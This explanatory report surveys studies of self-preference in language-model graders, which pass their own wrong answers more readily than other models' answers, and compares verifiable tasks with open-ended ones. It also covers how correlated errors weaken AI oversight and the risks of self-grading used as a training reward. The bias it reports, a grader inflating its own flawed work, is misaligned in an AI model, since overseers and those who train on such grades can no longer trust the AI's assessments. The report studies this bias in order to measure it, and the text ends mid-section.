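# Self-preference in AI graders on verifiable and open-ended tasks

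## Self-grading, and what makes a task verifiable

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model to favour its own writing when it grades text. Researchers and companies now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as graders that read an answer and judge its quality or correctness. (The literature also calls a grader a judge, an evaluator or a verifier.) The model that wrote the answer is the generator. The grader and the generator are often the same model or members of one model family, meaning a single developer's line of models, such as the different sizes of Qwen2.5. Models in the same family tend to write alike and make similar mistakes.

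Model grading spread because human grading is slow and expensive, and models looked like good enough graders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with several thousand human votes and found that they agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

A model that favours its own answers may be right to do so, since they may be better. The concern is leniency that the answers don't deserve. Running a program can show whether it works, but most graders in these studies only read the code, and a subtly broken function may then be as arguable as an essay. Undeserved leniency could therefore easily be at least as common in grading code as in grading essays, even though it seems natural to expect more of it where correctness is open to interpretation.

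### How a model grades

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, so careful studies run every comparison in both orders. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of models, so twelve models make 66 pairs per question.

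A grader can instead give each answer a score, say from 1 to 10. This takes less compute, but slightly different answers can get the same score, and the scale tends to shift when the grader changes.

The newer format is the rubric, a list of separate criteria, each of which the grader marks as met or not met. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), rubrics avoid order effects and drifting scores because the grader doesn't compare answers or calibrate a scale. The paper uses HealthBench, a benchmark with 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria. Some criteria are negative, so the generator loses points for meeting them.

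More explicit grading criteria don't necessarily make grading more accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality, then tested whether pairwise comparisons or rubric scores better recovered the intended order. Practising attorneys recovered it far better with pairwise comparisons than with rubrics (a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150), and model graders showed the same pattern.

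### Where models grade their own work

Self-grading occurs in a benchmark when the grader is one of the models being ranked, or is related to one. Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, used GPT-4-Turbo as its default grader. Its developers' paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), reports that GPT models ranked slightly higher than human preference would put them, and Claude models lower.

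Newer models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers with the names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average.

In self-critique, a model checks its own draft and decides whether to keep or revise it. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on puzzles and planning problems. Accuracy rose over successive attempts when a sound external checker graded the answers. When the model graded its own answers, accuracy mostly collapsed, apart from a modest gain on a block-stacking problem, partly because the model rejected correct answers. This is good evidence that the model grades itself poorly, but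 it doesn't by itself show that the model is lenient.

A biased grade could do the most harm in training, where it becomes the reward, the number the model is trained to raise. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes a model that reasons about sound recordings. The model samples several lines of reasoning, and a copy of it compares each one with the others. The average result has the same weight in the reward as a check on the final answer. The external check keeps accuracy in the objective, and the self-grade ranks lines of reasoning that score the same on the check. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) covers tasks with no such check, where the model also writes the rubric.

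Zheng and colleagues gave an early report of self-preference, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared each model's win rate under model graders with its win rate under human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself one 25% higher. However, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the graders also favoured some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences were small, Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine whether the bias was real.

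More data alone would not have shown whether graders are biased towards their own answers, because MT-Bench consists mostly of open-ended questions. On such questions, a grader that favours long, detailed answers will rate its own highly if they are long and detailed, whether or not it favours them for being its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that without objective criteria it is hard to tell bias from a real difference in quality. The paper therefore uses tasks with known answers to isolate harmful self-preference, in which a grader favours its own output when it is the worse one. This approach depends heavily on what counts as verifiable.

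### Four questions inside "verifiable"

In writing about training, a verifiable task is usually one whose answers a program can mark. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, contrasts such tasks with the much larger number of real-world tasks that no program can check. In this report, a task is likewise verifiable if a fixed procedure, such as matching a number or running tests, can mark an answer right or wrong, and open-ended if it has several acceptable answers, whose quality depends on how one reads the criteria.

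But the line concerns the procedure and leaves open what a grader can do. At least four questions hide in the word:

- Does a right answer exist?
- Does the grader have access to it?
- How much work is checking?
- How much room do the criteria leave?

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a different list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei considers a task verifiable to the extent that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking is fast, one can check many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. This list suits Wei's purpose of predicting what AI developers can train models to do. It omits access, which Wei treats as something developers can supply in advance. For example, a competition problem becomes trivial to check once the answer key is available, and so does a program once there are good tests.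 For self-grading, access has to be considered separately, because a task can have all five properties for the researcher who holds the key and hardly any for the model grading the answer without it.

| Task | Right answer exists? | Grader has it? | Work of checking | Room in the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | No, but the rules are enough | Little | None |
| Program, read but not run | Yes, if the specification is clear | No | A lot | Little |
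| Factual question | Yes | Only if the model knows it | As much as answering | Little |
| Essay | No single one | No | A lot | Plenty |

Sudoku is among the easiest tasks to verify because a grader can check a grid without having the solution. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows a model checking a four-by-four grid. It goes through the given numbers, then the rows, columns and blocks, and finds two 1s in the second row. As the grid grows, solving gets harder much faster than checking does. The model still checks by reading, so it can make mistakes. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a language model is the "weak" verifier for Sudoku, and the "strong" verifier is a short deterministic program that compares each move with the grid's unique solution.

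Judging whether a program is correct is much harder by reading it than by running it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses 460 problems in Java and Python. The grader gets the problem description, the expected form of the function and a candidate, and must judge whether the candidate is correct. Its judgment is then checked against the results of a test suite, which it never sees. These results can be wrong too, since a faulty function may pass the tests, and a grader that rightly rejects it is then marked wrong. For one problem, a function with an empty body passed, so the problem was removed.

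Graders of code can also be too strict. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) asked models whether correct programs met their specifications, so every "no" was a mistake. Such mistakes lower a grader's accuracy, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate them from mistakes caused by leniency.

An answer to a factual question has no steps for a grader to trace. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine tasks and found that checking helped most in mathematics, logic and Sudoku. For questions of fact, they argue, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A model that has learned a wrong date will give that date and then approve it when grading. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had the grader answer each question first and use its own answer as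 the reference. Grading improved where that answer was right and got worse where it was wrong. This looks like a poor safeguard in self-grading, because the reference is likely to repeat the error.

A model can also grade a problem wrongly even when it is able to solve it. Zheng and colleagues found an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but graded wrongly because the answers it was grading misled it. On ten maths questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and putting a reference answer in the prompt cut it to 3. The sample is small, but the drop is large, and the questions were equally verifiable under all three prompts.

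The essay meets none of the four conditions. It has no single right answer to give the grader, and Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Even graders who agree on all the facts can disagree about how well it meets the criteria. A rubric reduces this disagreement more for some criteria than for others. "Contains no commas" leaves nothing to disagree about, and a program could check it in any essay, but "has a suitable tone" leaves graders nearly as free to disagree as they were without a rubric. So a single task often has both verifiable and open-ended criteria.

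Researchers call a task verifiable when they can check the answers with a program, but the AI grader may not have access to that check. In the study by Lu and colleagues, exact matching or a rule-checking program decided whether each answer was correct, while the grader got only the problem and the answer. Pombal and colleagues turned 5,685 unit tests, small automatic checks on a program's behaviour, into rubric criteria, and the grader had to judge each one without running the code. This leaves the grader uncertain, which may be enough for self-preference to occur.

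### The question, stated exactly

A grader's overestimation rate is the share of failed answers (or failed rubric criteria) that it wrongly passes. Counting only failures excludes deserved praise. A high rate on the grader's own failures is still weak evidence of self-preference, because the grader may be lenient toward all models. So one compares it with the same grader's rate on other models' failures, preferably leaving out models from its own family, as Pombal and colleagues do. This comparison gives the grader's extra leniency toward its own work, and the question is whether that extra leniency is larger on open-ended tasks than on verifiable ones.

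"Compared with" hides a choice. One can divide the two rates or subtract them:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{O_{\text{self}}}{O_{\text{others}}}, \qquad \text{gap} = O_{\text{self}} - O_{\text{others}},$$

where $O$ is the overestimation rate. The two can give opposite answers. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented example | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
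| Code | 4% | 0.2% | 20 | 3.8 points |
| Essays | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 10 points |

Out of 1,000 failed programs, this grader passes 40 if it wrote them and 2 if it didn't. For failed essays, the counts are 300 and 200. The grader's self-preference is therefore much greater on code when measured as a ratio, 20 compared with 1.5. The difference in counts is greater on essays, because self-preference lets through 100 extra bad essays per 1,000 but only 38 extra bad programs.

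The two measures suit different purposes. The ratio is good at showing whether a grader treats its own work differently, but it can become very large when the grader rarely passes other models' failures, and it cannot rise much above 1 when the grader usually passes them. A grader that passes 80% of others' failures cannot score above 1.25, even if it passes every failure of its own. The gap is closer to what someone relying on the grades would care about, which is how many more bad answers get through. Both measures assume that a model's own failures are no harder to spot than other models' failures, which is doubtful for the strongest models.

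The reversal also happens with real graders. In Pombal and colleagues' data, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has a higher ratio on code (1.54) than on HealthBench (1.16), but a larger gap on HealthBench (7.7 points) than on code (4.9). For OpenAI's GPT-5, both the ratio and the gap are larger on code.

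## Grading one's own answers when there is an answer key

With an answer key, a researcher can tell which of a grader's votes for its own answers were deserved. Chen and colleagues did this for eleven graders: five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, four of Meta's Llama 3 models and two of Google's Gemma 2. They range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and bigger models are usually stronger. Each grader answered every question, then compared its answers with those of the same seven models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often given each grader a different set of opponents, which made the graders hard to compare.

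The questions came from three benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 competition maths problems, and a script marks them by matching the final answer. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and the study used a random 1,000 of them. MBPP+ has tasks that involve writing short Python functions, which are run against tests.

The grader saw the question and the two answers without names, and answered A, B, or T for a tie. Every comparison ran in both orders. If one order gave a tie and the other a clear choice, the clear choice counted. Two opposite choices counted as a tie.

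In the prompts for MATH500 and MMLU, the grader is told to judge the "quality" of the answers, with no mention of correctness. In the code prompt, it is told to say which function is more accurate. A grader that picks a clearly explained wrong solution over a terse right one has arguably followed the maths prompt. So although the MATH500 problems have an answer key, the grader's criterion is fairly open-ended.

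### Deserved and undeserved votes

Take a single opponent. Let $D$ be the set of questions, $W$ the questions that only the grader got right, and $L$ those that only the opponent got right. Let $s$ be the number of questions on which the grader picks its own answer, with $s_W$ and $s_L$ the numbers within $W$ and $L$. Chen and colleagues' three measures are then:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{s}{|D|}, \qquad \text{legitimate share} = \frac{s_W}{s_W + s_L}, \qquad \text{harmful propensity} = \frac{s_L}{|L|}.$$

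The self-preference ratio is how often the grader picks its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. The legitimate share is the fraction of the grader's votes for itself that were correct, counting only questions where exactly one of the two answers is right. The harmful self-preference propensity is the fraction of questions on which the grader picked its own answer, counting only those it got wrong and the opponent got right. The study computes each measure separately for each of the seven opponents and averages the results.

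Suppose there are 100 questions. Only the grader is right on 40, only the opponent is right on 10, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 50. The grader picks itself on 36 of the 40, 6 of the 10 and 12 of the 50, so its self-preference ratio is 54%. When only one of the two is right, 36 of the grader's 42 votes for itself are correct, which makes its legitimate share 86%. But it also picks itself on 6 of the 10 questions where only the opponent is right, which makes its harmful propensity 60%.

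Suppose the same grader faces a stronger opponent, so that the grader alone is right on 10 questions and the opponent alone is right on 40. If the grader picks itself at the same rates as before, it does so on 9 of the 10 and 24 of the 40. The harmful propensity is still 60%, but the legitimate share drops to 9 of its 33 picks of itself, or 27%. The legitimate share depends heavily on how often the grader alone is right, so a high value is weak evidence of fair grading.

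The real data contain a case like this. On MMLU, 96% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate against the small Gemma-2-2B, compared with 45% against GPT-4o. Yet its harmful propensity was lower against GPT-4o, at 21% compared with 54% against Gemma-2-2B. It was less likely to back its own wrong answers against GPT-4o, but a smaller share of its votes for itself were legitimate because it had many more wrong answers to back.

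### What strong graders do when they are wrong

Better solvers were better graders. Chen and colleagues measured grading accuracy on the questions where exactly one answer was right, and it correlated with the grader's own score on the benchmark at 0.80 for MATH500, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for code. Better solvers also picked themselves more often. These are the MATH500 results for five of the eleven graders:

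| Grader | Grading accuracy | Self-preference ratio | Legitimate share | Harmful propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.2% | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 71.4% | 26.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1% | 1.7% | 84.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

For the two strongest graders, over 95% of the self-preference on MATH500 was legitimate, compared with between 81% and 89% on MMLU and code. As in the worked example, these figures are high partly because a 70-billion-parameter model rarely loses to opponents that are mostly much smaller.

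The last column is the alarming one. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own wrong answer in 86% of cases on MATH500, 73% on MMLU and 63% on code. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but defend them more. (Letting the grader reason before its verdict lowered these rates.)

The 86% should be treated with caution, partly because it is an unweighted average over opponents: 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A model this good at maths rarely loses to weak opponents, so each 100% probably covers only a handful of questions. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, they had only 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-72B. They recorded the probability of each vote instead of just the winning letter, and on those 20 the model gave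 its own answer an average probability of 54%.

The published tables also don't quite fit the formulas. Against Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5-72B has a legitimate share of 100% and a harmful propensity of 100%. Both can't be 100% if they use the same verdicts, because a single undeserved vote would pull the legitimate share below 100%. Perhaps the harmful figures record which answer the model leaned towards even when its verdict was a tie. In that case, the 86% would include many weak leanings as well as firm choices.

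The link between strength and harmful self-preference also varies a lot by family. On MATH500, the harmful propensity of the four Llama graders stays between 30% and 39% whatever their size, while that of the Qwen graders rises from 57% to 86%. The trend is generally weak on code. Harmful propensity differs less between tasks than between graders, averaging 53% on MATH500, 58% on MMLU and 51% on code across all eleven graders.

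The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't make a comparison with other models' failures. Chen and colleagues compare the 86% with the 55% of all comparisons in which Qwen2.5-72B picked itself, but that 55% mostly covers questions the model got right. Roytburg and colleagues measured how often the model picks another model's wrong answer over a right one. When they subtracted that rate, 20 of the 54 points remained.

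### Would the same pattern appear on essays?

Chen and colleagues tested no open-ended tasks, but they argue that their findings should extend to such tasks. First, whatever causes self-preference, such as a model assigning high probability to a familiar style or a side effect of its training, is a property of the model, so it is still present when there is no answer key. Second, open-ended work has verifiable parts. For example, someone grading a persuasive essay has to check its facts and logic as well as its style.

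The argument from shared causes makes some self-preference on essays likely, but gives little indication of how much. A grader might favour its own wrong maths answer for at least two reasons: it prefers the familiar style, or it repeats the mistake that produced the answer. Essays offer plenty of style to favour but often contain no single mistake to repeat. Self-preference could therefore be stronger or weaker on essays than in maths, depending on which cause contributes more in maths, and the study doesn't separate the two.

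The point about verifiable parts is sound, since a model will probably also accept its own factual mistakes when it grades its own essay. But how much that changes the overall grade depends on how much weight the grader gives to facts, which we can't learn from MATH500 results.

Roytburg and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison, since they cover the same three benchmarks and three tasks without an exact key: general instructions from AlpacaEval, translation, and truthfulness questions. On average, subtracting the preference for other models' wrong answers removed 99% of the measured self-preference in maths and 89% in code, compared with 83% in translation, 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on truthfulness. MMLU is an exception among the tasks with a key, because seven of the eleven graders still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers after the subtraction.

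Three graders were tested on all six tasks, and their results differed. Gemma-2-9B had no self-preference left on maths, code or MMLU, but still had 23 points on AlpacaEval, 8 on translation and 12 on truthfulness. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern with smaller numbers. Qwen2.5-7B kept between 3 and 12 points on every task, with no clear split between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Testing Gemma-2-9B only on verifiable tasks would therefore have wrongly suggested that it had no self-preference on chat. However, the labels for the open-ended tasks are less reliable, because a majority vote of three other models determined which answer was worse.

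### Passing or failing a single answer

In self-critique, the model usually has to pass or fail a single answer. Lu and colleagues studied this setting with the 37 models and nine tasks mentioned earlier. Most of their results come from the 21 models that had gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The other 16 are base models, which haven't gone through it. The prompt asks the grader to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, so the grader isn't told when the answer is its own.

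Each grader marked its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. To compare these settings, Lu and colleagues introduced a measure called verifier gain. Imagine drawing answers from a generator until the grader passes one, and then submitting that one. In the long run, the share of submitted answers that are right equals the grader's precision, meaning the share of passed answers that are right. Verifier gain is the improvement over submitting the first answer drawn:

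$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a,$$

where $a$ is the generator's accuracy, $t$ is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it passes (the overestimation rate).

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a grader passes 95% of right answers. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right and 57 of those pass. If the grader also passes 70% of the 40 wrong answers, 28 wrong answers pass, so 57 of the 85 passed answers are right. This is 67%, a gain of 7 points over the generator's 60%. If the grader passes only 30% of the wrong answers, 12 wrong answers pass, so 57 of the 69 passed answers are right, or 83%. Being less lenient towards wrong answers therefore raises the gain to 23 points, more than three times as much.

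The measure also identifies graders that have high accuracy but don't improve results. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a grader that passes everything has a grading accuracy of 90% and a gain of zero. Lu and colleagues checked the formula by resampling, with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question. The formula predicted the real improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

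Self-grading gave the smallest gains, grading within the family somewhat larger ones, and grading across families the largest. Self-grading gave almost no gain for the strongest reasoning models in the study, Qwen3 and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

This ranking isn't by itself evidence of self-preference, because gain depends on how much room there is to improve. A grader with no self-preference might pass 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If its own answers are right 90% of the time, its gain on them is under 7 points. On the answers of a generator that is right half the time, its gain is 26 points. A strong model's own answers similarly leave little room for gain, while those of the average other model leave a lot.

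The overestimation rate is better evidence, since it counts only wrong answers. Lu and colleagues found that graders with higher solving accuracy passed more of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Similarly, post-training in both Qwen families made the models better solvers but raised the rate at which they passed their own wrong answers.

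Even this comparison has a confound. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger generators make errors that graders find harder to spot. A strong model grading itself faces only such errors, while answers from other model families include many obvious ones. It could therefore pass more of its own wrong answers simply because their errors are subtler.

Every grader has to mark every model's wrong answers before one can separate self-preference from how well disguised each model's errors are. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, did this with six models that read images, using medical picture questions that come with reference answers. They collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models mark each one with the author hidden, which produced 122,364 verdicts. Their statistical model accounts for how lenient each grader is and how easily each generator's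 errors pass, then estimates any remaining difference when a model grades its own errors.

All six graders favoured their own errors. Their odds of passing a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when they had written it themselves. For example, a grader that passes 60% of wrong answers written by others would pass about 78% of comparable ones of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end. Self-preference can therefore be large even on questions with an answer key, and the quality of the errors doesn't explain it away.

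The graders favoured their own right answers too. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average about 7 points stronger for the wrong ones. The difference was 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B, but close to zero or negative for three of the six graders.

### Graders that resemble the generator

Graders' leniency towards their relatives suggests that leniency depends partly on how similar two models are. Lu and colleagues tested this by converting each written solution into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measuring how close two models' solutions were on average. They excluded self-grading, where similarity is perfect by definition. Graders passed more wrong answers when they were more similar to the generator, both within families (24 pairs) and across them (108 pairs). The gain fell as similarity rose across families, but gains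 within families were too small to show a clear trend.

They repeated the analysis, this time measuring similarity by the probability that the grader would assign to the generator's text. They first subtracted each generator's average, because nearly every model assigns a high probability to Llama 3's short, conventional solutions. Graders again accepted more wrong answers from generators similar to themselves.

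Similar models may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each grader overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from its own company or family, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes overlap with their own, and that mistakes overlap more as models become more capable.

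On this account, self-preference on verifiable tasks is mostly the extreme case of a grader agreeing with a model that makes the same mistakes. The grader doesn't need to recognise its own writing. That would make the problem harder to avoid, since switching graders only helps if the new one makes different mistakes.

### Sudoku, matrices and facts

A program can mark the answers to all nine of Lu and colleagues' tasks, but checking helped most in Sudoku, maths (the GSM8K and AIME problem sets) and 3SAT, a logic puzzle solved by finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It helped less with factual questions, because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it.

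Matrix multiplication behaves like the factual questions, even though it needs no knowledge of the world and has exactly one right answer. To check a product of two 4×4 matrices, the grader more or less has to multiply them again, because the randomised shortcut saves little on matrices this small. So the relevant property seems to be whether checking an answer is easier than solving the problem.

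Lu and colleagues attribute the good results on Sudoku and 3SAT to the gap between solving and checking, which grows as puzzles get larger. But their puzzles were small. The Sudoku grids had 12 empty cells out of 81, and the 3SAT puzzles had at most eight variables, so at most 256 combinations to try. A better explanation is probably that the grader can test answers to these puzzles one rule at a time, without retracing how the generator got there.

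Medical picture questions are at the other extreme, because checking an answer there amounted to solving the problem again with the same weaknesses. Jin and colleagues hid a model's wrong answers and asked the same model to answer the questions again. In 79% of cases it gave the same error or one compatible with it, and in a separate analysis it reached the right answer only 8% of the time.

These findings don't directly show whether self-preference is larger where checking is hard. Lu and colleagues' analysis of task types measures how well graders tell right answers from wrong ones, and a grader can do that badly without favoring its own answers. The results on MMLU, where checking is about as hard as answering, hint that self-preference is larger on such tasks. Of Chen and colleagues' three benchmarks, MMLU had the highest average harmful propensity and kept the most self-preference after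 Roytburg and colleagues' correction.

### Models that already check their work

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain very little from grading their own answers because they may already check them while solving, so a further check would catch few remaining errors. This explanation does not require bias. To test it, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". The phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

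Counting phrases shows that a model writes as if it were checking its work, but other studies suggest that much of this apparent checking achieves little. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) finds that checking steps often make up a third or more of a reasoning model's solution and are more common on MATH500 than on the harder AIME problems. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that over 90% of the reflections after a model's first answer confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

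If the built-in checks catch so few errors, they still leave errors that a separate check might find, so the simple version of the explanation looks weak. Checks in the middle of a solution, before any answer exists, may catch more, but the studies of later reflection don't measure those.

A model may grade its own wrong answers more leniently than other models' without favouring them for being its own. If it checks its answers before submitting them, the errors that remain are ones it missed, and it will tend to miss them again when grading. Other models' errors haven't been through that check, so it would probably catch more of them. This leniency would distort the grades in the same way as favouritism.

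Built-in checking can't fully explain why models stand by their wrong answers. Qwen2.5 models almost never check themselves unprompted, according to Lu and colleagues, yet a Qwen2.5 model stood by its wrong maths answers 86% of the time.

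## Measuring self-preference when there is no answer key

Essays, advice and summaries have no answer key, so a model that prefers its own essay may be biased or may have written the better one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the problem in a formula. (This is a different team from Chen, Wei and colleagues, who ran the maths experiments.) They treat a grader's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus the grader's bias. The probability that the grader picks its own answer is then

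$$P(\text{picks own}) = \sigma(q + b),$$

where $q$ is how much better its own answer really is, $b$ is its bias towards itself, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. An experiment reveals only the left-hand side. Comparing a model's scores for its own texts with its scores for other models' texts, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng did with summaries, leaves quality and bias mixed together.

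In maths, the answer key supplies $q$. For open-ended tasks, researchers have tried four substitutes: the verdicts of other models, human ratings, pairs of answers that seem equally good, and different write-ups of the same facts. The errors in each substitute can vary with the type of task, so a substitute can create a false difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks, or hide a real one.

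### Other models as the reference

Chen, Wang and colleagues used a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a neutral reference. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models as graders, chosen to be unrelated to the panel, although Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. Two models answered the same 500 AlpacaEval instructions, and each then picked the better answer in every pair, seeing the pair in both orders. The researchers repeated this with 500 German-to-English translations and 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. A grader's self-preference is the share of wins it gives itself minus the share the panel gives it.

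The subtraction can reverse a conclusion. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins and Llama gave it 50.0%, which alone would suggest self-preference. But the panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself.

Small models had by far the highest scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B overstated its win rate against Llama-3.1-70B by 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B overstated its own by only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend large models as graders. But on MATH500, the larger Qwen models favored their own wrong answers more often. These findings can both be true because the panel method averages over all comparisons, and a large model loses so few that favoring its own answers in those cases hardly changes the average.

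The smallest model's score may not reflect self-preference. Suppose the panel gives a tiny model 8% of the wins. If that model grades by tossing a coin, it gives itself 50%, and the 42-point gap counts as self-preference even though it favours no one. When Roytburg and colleagues corrected earlier findings for weak grading, only 51% of the examples stayed statistically significant.

Coin-tossing also distorts comparisons between tasks. It produces a high score where the two models differ widely in quality and a score near zero where they are evenly matched. The base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points in one AlpacaEval pairing, but 2.5 points on translation against Qwen2.5-7B. The lower translation score might mean that self-preference is weaker when a source sentence constrains the answer, or it might just as easily mean that the two models translate about equally well.

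The method assumes that the panel's own biases roughly cancel out. They can't do so if the panel's members make the same mistakes, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that they often do. In that study, nine model graders labelled about 1,000 items that had an answer key. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent graders would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation between graders' errors, $\bar\phi$, into a number of independent votes:

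$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Three graders with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7.

Self-preference can be hidden when the panel and the grader share a bias. If both overrate long answers, and the grader writes long answers, subtracting the panel's scores from the grader's removes the bias it should measure. Style doesn't affect marking by an answer key, so comparing maths marked by a key with essays marked by a panel could understate self-preference on the essays. If the panel dislikes the grader's style, the comparison could overstate it.

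Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with people's on 100 AlpacaEval instructions. People gave Llama-3.1-70B 63% of the wins over Llama-3.1-8B, and the panel gave it 66%. The two agreed on 74% of items, compared with about 54% if they had voted independently at those rates. This is fair evidence that the panel can recognise the stronger of two related models, but it doesn't test whether the panel prefers one family's style to another's.

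*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that graders favour answers from their own model family. Graders from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared the four families' answers to 194 open-ended prompts, and no model graded its own text. The better measure of bias holds the answers fixed and changes the grader. For Qwen, it is how much more support Qwen's answers get from a Qwen grader than from the other three. By that measure, Qwen and Yi both favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4. Comparing a grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), but those results mostly reflected which family wrote better answers.

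A panel's make-up can affect the outcome. When one grader came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

Awuni and colleagues also found that 55% of verdicts flipped when the answers swapped places. They counted each flip as a tie, which is a sensible precaution but lowers any measured preference for a related model. The average preference was 21 points among verdicts that didn't flip, compared with 6.7 overall, although these verdicts came disproportionately from graders that flipped less often. If flips are more common on open-ended tasks, where the better answer is less obvious, counting them as ties would hide more self-preference there than in maths.

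*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to image captions. Twelve models wrote captions, and each scored its own and the others'. In one condition the graders also saw captions written by people, the closest thing to an answer key for this task. All twelve favoured their own captions in both conditions. However, the study measures self-preference in standard deviations, which show how unusual a grader's score for itself is compared with the other graders' scores, but not how many points self-preference adds. The highest value was 3.02, and the maximum possible with twelve graders is about 3.3. The results therefore show that human captions didn't remove self-preference, but not whether they reduced it.

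### Human ratings as the reference

People can replace the panel, but their scores aren't directly comparable with a model's. A grader may be more generous than people towards every answer, including its own. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle this with a regression, a method that splits a score into contributions from several causes. In slightly simplified notation, it is

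$$\text{grader's score} = a + \beta H + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \eta + \text{error}.$$

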